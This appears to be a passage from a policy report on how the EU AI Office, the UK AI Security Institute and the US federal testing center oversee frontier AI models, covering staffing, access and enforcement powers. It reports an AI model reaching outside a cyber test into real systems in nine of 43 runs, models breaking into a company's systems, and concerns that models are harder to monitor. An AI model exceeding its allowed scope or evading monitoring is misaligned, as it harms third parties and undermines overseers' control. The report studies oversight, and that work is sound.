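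Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of real enforcement"), lists the powers by article:

- Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and, where necessary, demand access.
- Article 93 lets it order corrective measures, which can include withdrawing the model.
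- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations, with access to source code. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

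Providers can contest a decision to classify their model as a systemic risk, and Novelli and colleagues expect that rich companies could use such challenges to delay the stricter rules. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the testing incidents for which the Office is looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. As of late November 2026, the only publicly known uses of the new powers were requests for information.

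### How many people work there

When the Commission presented the Office in May 2024, it promised that the Office would have more than 140 staff by the time it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 people and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

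In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in answer to a parliamentary question that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most people in that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

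The lower figures in the press appear to cover the safety unit alone. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and the New York Times reported about 40 in September. Vacancies or different ways of counting administrative staff could explain the difference. But more than 36 people enforce the Act, because the European Commission lists a separate unit for regulation and compliance. The remaining units do other work, such as supporting research and innovation.

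On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced that the Office would gain 38 more staff, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). These are separate from the safety unit's existing staff, and if all of them joined the unit, it would nearly double in size. The unit had about 40 staff in September, which suggests that the additional staff had not yet arrived or that the Office had placed them in other units.

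Forty people provide 480 person-months of work in a year. Stein and colleagues estimate that thoroughly evaluating one high-risk model takes 40 to 400 person-months, so forty people could evaluate between one and twelve such models a year if they did no other work, such as answering letters, attending meetings or writing guidance.

Two prominent demands for more staff start from different baselines. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament (MEP), called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units together. An open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts, described in AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) ("The EU AI Act has 36 officials"), asked the Commission to expand the team of 36 to 160 by 2030. On Stein and colleagues' figures, 160 people could thoroughly evaluate between about five and 48 models a year. Meeting the letter's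 target would make a real difference, but 2030 is late given that some companies release several models a year.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Transformer found job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low taxes. Those are good salaries in most fields, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer a particular candidate more, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute can pay above normal civil service rates.

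The Commission's hiring rules also shrink the pool of candidates. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was more a political wish than a formal requirement. Many Europeans with the right skills have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. It has since appointed an adviser. These vacancies were more serious than vacancies among junior staff because the people in these jobs would decide what to test and which results to believe.

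Money was also tight. Transformer cites €46.5 million for the Office, compared with the British institute's initial £100 million, though these figures are a poor guide to what either spends now. A larger budget would pay for more posts, but the Commission would also have to change its pay scales or citizenship rule to fill them with the people it wants.

The Office has nevertheless attracted some strong candidates, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute. At least two of its staff moved in the other direction in 2025.

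### Buying evaluations from outside

Contractors can help the Office avoid the limits of its pay scales, because private laboratories can pay their engineers market rates. The Act lets the Office commission outside evaluations, and the Commission plans to expand the supply. In July 2026 the Commission announced a call to establish an EU evaluation capacity that would support the Office by strengthening third-party testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission expects this capacity to be operational in 2027.

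Hiring contractors could work well for tests that the Office can specify, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The Office would still need its own experts to choose the tests, notice when a contractor has made them too easy and defend the results against a company's lawyers. It would also have to check whether a contractor hopes to sell services to the company it is testing. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX suggests that the Office should keep enough testing in-house for its staff to recognize poor work.

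### The first requests for information

From August 2025, providers had to notify the European Commission when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models. At first, the Office received information from these providers and discussed how they assessed and reduced risks, in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Most of the relevant providers had also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the Act's requirements.

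On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the Office sent its first formal requests. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in their dealings with the Office, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

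Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants and a deadline. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices") that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. She did not name them, and said that others received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

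Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had failed to publish the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

An official with no technical training could check that a company had answered every question. Judging the answers takes more:

| What the Commission asked | What it takes to judge the answer |
|---|---|
| How do you stop people, or an AI, from stealing the model? | Security engineers who know how a theft would work and can inspect the company's systems |
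| How much access do outside evaluators get? | People who have run evaluations and know which tests a given level of access rules out |
| What do you do with outside safety recommendations? | Engineers who can test the model before and after a change |
| How do you monitor use after release? | Analysts who can work out what kinds of misuse the monitoring would miss |
| How do you comply with copyright rules? | Lawyers to spot a missing summary; data specialists to spot an incomplete one |

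Suppose a company replies that an outside laboratory tested its model for two weeks before release. The laboratory might have had only a version that refuses dangerous requests, and so could not have measured what the model can do if someone gets around the refusals. The company might also have changed the model after the test. An experienced evaluator would ask about both possibilities, while a generalist might record only that an outside test took place.

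The same problem affects questions about management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the code's commitments, which requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An official can use the report's detailed checklist to see whether a company has named somebody for each role, but can't judge whether that person has enough computing power without knowing how much good safety tests need.

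New York's consumer department reviewed published hiring audits but missed most of the potential violations. The AI Office could likewise obtain excellent documents and fail to notice their problems.

In autumn 2026 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are more pointed than the August ones, which suggests that the Commission had read the companies' public accounts closely.

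### Getting access to Mythos

Mythos is an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was able to test it from September 2026, about five months after Anthropic announced it. ENISA supports the Commission but is separate from the AI Office.

- In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and restricted it to selected organizations.
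- In May, 30 MEPs called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. A Commission spokesperson told IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, that the Commission would secure access after August if it needed to.
- On 29 May Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco and then offered ENISA access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA could not start, because the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model.
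- A US government directive barred foreign nationals from using the version called Mythos 5, so Anthropic disabled it worldwide. The restriction ended on 30 June.
- On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to demand access.
- On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it.

The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It did not mention using its new powers or any test by the AI Office. Those powers may still have helped, since a company negotiating in August knew that the Commission could soon demand access rather than request it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement.

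ENISA's access was also limited, since it could use the model only for defensive purposes and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which safeguards were switched on in ENISA's version. Defensive testing can help ENISA protect hospitals and power grids, but it is different from checking whether Anthropic properly assessed its model's risks, which the AI Office would need to do.

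OpenAI was much quicker than Anthropic, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The difference shows how much access still depended on the company, but it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for the whole delay. A legal order could have overcome a company's reluctance, but not an American export restriction or the EU's lack of secure facilities in June. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which should remove one cause of delay for the next model.

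### National authorities

The AI Office deals mainly with general-purpose models. National authorities will enforce most of the rules for other AI systems, including the human oversight duty in Article 14. The Act required member states to set up their supervision by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. Notifying the Commission is one of the easier steps and doesn't show whether the authority's staff can test a system. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission acknowledged that successful enforcement would depend on countries designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

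Governments can create a new agency, give the job to an existing one or set up a centre of AI experts inside an existing regulator. Novelli and colleagues consider the last option the most promising for Germany, where the centre could sit in the banking regulator or the Federal Network Agency. Lawyers and computer scientists would form teams for particular cases and draw on colleagues who know the industry. Bank supervisors have decades of experience with statistical models, but Basel II showed that such experience doesn't guarantee they can check them.

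The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure has been working with UNESCO on how to prepare these authorities. Their EU-funded project brought supervisors and researchers together in May 2025. According to UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), participants concluded that authorities need both new legal powers and the ability to interpret how systems behave in use. Several authorities had found networks of fellow supervisors useful for learning to do this.

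Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, offers the most practical advice in the collection. He suggests that an authority with few resources start by putting somebody in charge of AI oversight and building a structured library of cases. Better-resourced authorities could add a specialist monitoring unit, and the most advanced could observe systems in real time. A shared library would be particularly useful in the EU, because companies often sell the same software in many countries. An inspector in Portugal could look up how a hiring tool had failed in Finland before testing it. The project collected experts' advice and did not measure whether authorities that followed it caught more problems.

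The Commission is taking on enforcement for some AI systems as well as models. The procedural rules for this were still a draft in November 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* shows. The Commission's enforcement may help countries with weak authorities, but it gives the Office more to do.

### Too few people or too little will?

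Voss and the think tanks believe that the Office needs more people. The Future Society and two other civil society groups made the strongest case for this in a further open letter in November 2026. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The power to fine a company for a false declaration is of little use if nobody can check the declaration.

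Other critics worry more about the Office's willingness to act. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through Parliament, urged the Office to use its powers more actively after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Tech Policy Press that Europe had responded with silence. The Office also has political reasons to be cautious. The US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute, and the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act to help European companies compete.

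The Commission responds that the Office has a technically trained safety unit, help from ENISA and 38 more staff due to join. It also defends the Office's cooperative approach, and an official told Tech Policy Press that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. A small team can learn a great deal this way without spending months on legal procedure. But companies that volunteer information can choose what to leave out, so the Office needs to check some of their claims against its own tests.

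The copyright requests offer a simple way to tell the two problems apart. Anyone with a web browser can see whether a company has published a summary of its training data, so the Office needs no engineers to check. A shortage of technical staff would therefore be a poor excuse for failing to penalize companies that continue to ignore the requirement. It would be a much better explanation if the Office acted on missing summaries but left the security answers unexamined for months.

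The arrival of the 38 new staff offers another test of whether the Office was short of people. If they join the units that carry out evaluations and the number of evaluations rises, it probably was. If the number stays the same, internal records could help explain why. A long queue of evaluations that managers had approved but nobody had time to carry out would support the critics who want 160 or 200 staff. Completed evaluations that recommended action but led to no order or fine would mean that the extra staff had addressed the wrong problem.

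## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and leading companies have let it test their models before release, but it cannot make them do so. In September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to put that access in doubt. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model but has about 40 people to test it.

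### Staff, money and pay

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its job is to research and test advanced AI so that governments understand the risks. It does not license models or fine companies.

The AI Security Institute says on its website that its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Stein and colleagues estimate that 100 people could thoroughly evaluate between three and 30 high-risk models a year if they did nothing else, but the institute's staff also study how AI persuades people, how well safeguards work and how to keep control of advanced systems.

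The institute can pay above normal civil service rates, though still less than AI companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider its recruitment a success despite the lower salaries. They cite the Civil Service Commission's account of its support for urgent and specialist recruitment. The commission regulates government hiring and can allow exceptions to the rule that civil servants must be hired through open competition.

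Besides salary, the institute's recruitment pitch mentions computing power, "priority access to top models" and the chance to work as if in a start-up. If companies stopped sharing their models, the institute might therefore lose staff as well as the ability to test those models.

The institute began with £100 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026 for testing, research and technical standards. If each technical employee costs roughly £200,000 a year, including overheads and some computing, the new money would pay for about 600 person-years of work, such as 200 people for three years. By Stein and colleagues' figures, that is enough for 18 to 180 thorough evaluations, provided that companies hand over their models.

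### One evaluation, from access to publication

The institute's cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model is a good example of what this money pays for, partly because the test went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the set-up.

The institute first needed a version of Mythos 5 that ordinary customers cannot get. This version ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so refusals would not hide what the model could do.

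The institute then gave Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Security specialists need to design such exercises, because a network that every model or no model could break into would not show which models are dangerous.

The institute ran the exercise 43 times. Repetition matters because a model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. If it does something in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that the testers never see it in *n* runs is:

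chance of missing it = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In nine of the 43 runs (21 percent), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. If 21 percent was its true rate, a team that did only five runs would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even 43 runs would have a 42 percent chance of missing something that happens once in 50 runs, and getting that chance below 5 percent would take about 150 runs. Each run takes computing time, and somebody has to work out what the model did, because a count of captured flags would not have shown that it had reached outside the simulation.

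It could do so because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026 and has since stopped enabling internet access by default. On 23 October Anthropic published its own investigation of the nine runs, alongside an independent report on the institute's website.

The incident reflects badly on the institute's competence, since a body that tests dangerous capabilities ought to contain them. The institute's decision to publish an account of its mistake counts in favour of its honesty, and outsiders learned something about Mythos 5 that the exercise was not designed to measure.

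It is harder to judge how much the institute's tests have improved models in general. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, write that pre-deployment evaluations identified dozens of vulnerabilities. This is evidence that the tests find real problems, but the number alone does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies fixed.

### Inspect and the gap between open and closed models

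Some of the institute's work does not depend on any company's permission. For example, it built Inspect, software for running evaluations, and released it for anyone to use. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a scorer that judges the results. To test computer skills, an evaluator might write 50 programming problems, let the model use a sealed-off computer to solve them, and have the scorer check whether each program works. The evaluator can then repeat the same test on another model.

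Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect. They want it to become the industry standard because new testing firms would save the cost of building their own tools and British firms could hire people who already know it. A shared tool also makes it easier for one evaluator to check another's results. But a fault in widely used scoring code could mislead many evaluators in the same way, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

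The institute can also test open models, whose weights anyone can download, without asking for access. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

This gap indicates how long a government has to prepare. A company can put safeguards on a closed model and block customers who misuse it, but people who download an open model can remove its safeguards. If the institute finds a dangerous cyber skill in a closed model on its release day, it may have only four months before criminals can run an open model with a similar skill on their own computers. Testing the closed model before release would give the institute more time. The estimate covers only cyber skills, and the next open model could be further behind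 or closer.

The measurement requires closed models for comparison. Without early access, the institute could still test many of them after release as an ordinary customer, but usually with safeguards on. It might not be able to test a model such as Mythos, which only approved partners can use.

### How the institute lost access in autumn 2026

The dispute took about six weeks to unfold in public:

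- **1 September:** Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only US organizations could use it. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute when releasing a model.
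- **3 September:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tested that week.
- **22 September:** Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- **24 September:** Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.
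- **11 October:** The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This has some logic, since a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. A senior official also gave the simpler reason that "they're American companies".

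Anthropic appears to have complied. It withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the request became public, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI's response is less clear. The company had let the institute test Astra but declined to comment on the request, and neither company answered ITPro's questions about it.

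The official also said that US policy had been to review "every new frontier model" first. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of Astra, unless US agencies had already finished reviewing the model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the reversal. If open models are four months behind, 40 days is a third of the time available to prepare.

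*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) explains that the reversal let American developers share models with the institute without defying the Trump administration. They could still refuse, so "restored" overstates what the institute gained. At the time, the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

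### What depending on goodwill does to an expert body

None of this reflected badly on the institute's expertise, since it had the same staff and tools on 24 September as in August. The change resulted from a decision in Washington, in which the institute had no say.

Dependence on goodwill also makes the companies' decisions hard to interpret. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the institute published its embarrassing report on Mythos 5. The US government's policy is a much better explanation for this than a wish to punish the institute, particularly since Anthropic published its own investigation in October. But a company that did want to punish the institute could do the same thing and would not have to give a reason.

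The government may also have to be careful. When Business Matters reported the missing test, the Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic. That may have been ordinary diplomacy, but a regulator with a right to access the model could have set a deadline.

The companies are also giving Britain more to lose. In the same October announcement as the £120 million, HM Treasury promised £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in support, or twice the public money. Mercer (2026), in *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, explains what each will provide:

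| Company | Maximum value | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing power, credits for using its models, trusted access to relevant models |
| Anthropic | £100 million | Credits for using its models, trusted access, technical support |

The laboratory is separate from the institute, and neither company is paying for its own evaluation. Credits are worth less to a government than cash, because it can spend them only on the company's products, and they probably cost the company less than their stated value. But the laboratory and the institute belong to the same government. A minister who expects £100 million of help from a company might hesitate to back an institute report that damages it, even if nobody at the company mentions the connection. The government could reduce this risk by publishing the terms of the offers, including whether the companies can withdraw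 them, and by guaranteeing the laboratory enough money to buy its computing elsewhere.

### The letter of 29 November

The institute has influence inside the British government. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They stressed that they were highly uncertain how far it would go, but warned that AI could outpace people's ability to keep it under control if development continued as it was.

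Burnham read this warning to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also proposed four principles for international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Under independent verification, outside experts would check how developers manage risks, and might work inside the companies to do so.

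Whittlestone and Clark had feared that a government would set up a measurement body and fail to connect it to the people who make decisions. Britain has avoided that failure. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was written, and he said that people in the industry were worried too. The institute is valuable here because it can check some of what company leaders tell him.

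The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's measures. He still only asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they could legally decline. The institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

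### Should the law guarantee access?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Parliament would have to legislate to give the institute a right to see models. The events of September are the best argument for such a law. As far as the reporting shows, the White House made a request, not an order. A company with only a voluntary arrangement with Britain had little reason to resist its own government, but if it had been under a legal duty, it could have told Washington that it had no choice.

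A legal right of access would also apply to every developer. Under a voluntary system, companies that cooperate spend time on outside tests and risk bad publicity, while a company that declines avoids both. The institute would be freer to publish criticism if it could not lose access as a result.

The case for a voluntary, research-led body is that companies tell it more. A company's engineers can ask the institute's researchers for help with a problem they do not yet understand, without fearing that the conversation will lead to a fine. If disclosure were compulsory, lawyers might check every answer and hand over only what the law specifies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* makes the related point that institutes may find it easier to work with companies when other agencies regulate them. The Mythos 5 investigation is consistent with this, because Anthropic examined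 its model's bad behaviour and published an account of it when it could have left the subject to the institute.

This argument is plausible, but no one has measured how much a legal power would reduce candour. A voluntary system can also lack candour, because the company decides which models to share and can be completely open about those while saying nothing about one it keeps back. For example, frank conversations about Mythos 5 did not help the institute assess Mythos 5.1.

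British law would have limits too. A law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to US organizations. Such a law might also lead companies to release models later in Britain than elsewhere. Parliament could instead place duties on companies with British operations, which would work best for Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London. Even those duties might fail against a binding US export ban, such as the one on Mythos 5 in June, because the company would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

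Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to make the institute less dependent on early access to models. They suggest that it support British testing firms, help government set requirements for the AI it buys, and research ways to verify what AI agents and their developers are doing. This work would be useful, and the US government could not stop the institute from doing it. But the institute's advice on testing is valuable largely because its staff work on the newest models. After a few years without access to those models, its advice would be based on outdated experience, and its best researchers might have left for places with better access.

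A reserve power would be a reasonable compromise. The institute would continue to arrange tests by agreement, and a minister or separate regulator could order access only if a company refused or missed a deadline. The law would have to specify which models it covered, how long before release the institute would get them, and whether safeguards would be off. It could also bar the regulator from fining a company based on information the company had volunteered to the institute. The EU already had such a power when its cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5, though the power may not have helped. Britain had no comparable power to cite in September.

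## The United States' federal AI testing center

The US government has its own AI testing center in the Commerce Department. The center has published detailed assessments of advanced models, but in June 2026 officials told it to pause its public reports. That month, an executive order made national security agencies responsible for the most sensitive tests. The United States can test frontier models, but outsiders now have little way to judge how well it does so or whether politics affects the results.

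### One center, three names

The center began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a software trade association's response to draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, names Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director. NIST had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company.

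In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. The center had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of them from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. Following that order, the center had by October taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

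The center has no enforcement authority. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The closest the center comes to enforcement is an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement.

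The center also has to promote the industry whose products it tests. In March, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for the center, the first of which was to support the spread of AI through the American economy. According to the official page, the center's job also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If the center reported that an American model was dangerous, it would give those governments a reason to regulate.

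### Directors and money

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to the company was part of the reason. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) ("Head of US Commerce Department AI testing body resigns"). In November the head of NIST was still serving as acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

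Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget and calls the center "tiny". A rough calculation suggests how much testing different budgets could buy, if a technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads and some computing, and a thorough evaluation takes the 40 to 400 person-months that Stein and colleagues estimated:

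| Annual budget | Technical staff | Thorough evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026) | 40 | 1 to 12 |
| $20 million (House bill) | 80 | 2 to 24 |
| $80 million (roughly the British budget) | 320 | 10 to 96 |
| $100 million (withdrawn amendment to the House bill) | 400 | 12 to 120 |

These figures are generous, because the center's staff also write guidelines and help develop standards. With its current budget, the center could probably examine a few important models well each year, but not every major release.

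### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It deals with one kind of danger, the ability of AI models to attack computer systems. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four parts:

1. **A classified benchmark.** Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to develop a secret procedure for measuring models' cyber capabilities. NIST is one of the bodies they consult.
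2. **A threshold.** The agencies also had to establish how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. **Early access.** A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select organizations that will get the model before the public, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

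The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the government may see it well before customers do. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The draft's consultation process did not include the Commerce Secretary, so the department with the government's AI testing center nearly had no formal part in the most important tests.

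Thirty days is short for a thorough evaluation, which would need 40 to 400 people working at the same time. Testing cyber capability alone should need fewer people, and the NSA has far more staff than the center. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks.

It is also unclear how voluntary the process is. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the government began requiring its approval of the lists of partners given early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter told CNBC otherwise. A month earlier, a government directive had led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 worldwide. After that, a company may not feel free to decline a request, whatever the order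 says about licences.

### Who decides that a model is covered?

The order is vague about what the NSA director decides. One sentence tells the agencies to develop the benchmark, determine the threshold and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next says that the director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean that the director sets the threshold. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) takes it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

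The federation objects to combining these roles because it would leave nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake. Suppose the benchmark tested whether a model could find flaws in ordinary office software but not in the systems that control power stations. A model that was unusually good at attacking power stations could fall below the threshold, and the government would never ask for early access to it. The people best placed to notice the gap might be those who designed the benchmark.

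The FAA also sets and applies standards for aircraft, but its rules are public, so manufacturers, pilots and academics can argue that a rule is wrong. A classified threshold prevents most of that criticism. The NSA also has its own interest, because a model that is good at breaking into computers could be useful for intelligence work. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

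The federation proposes that federally funded research and development centers assess the models before the government decides. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Agency officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services.

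This would provide a useful second opinion, but not a fully independent one. The proposal relies on the centers' existing relationships with the agencies that design the benchmark, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The assessors would have good reasons to avoid offending the department. The extra step would also take up some of the 30 days. The federation considers the added time and cost manageable because the centers are already under contract.

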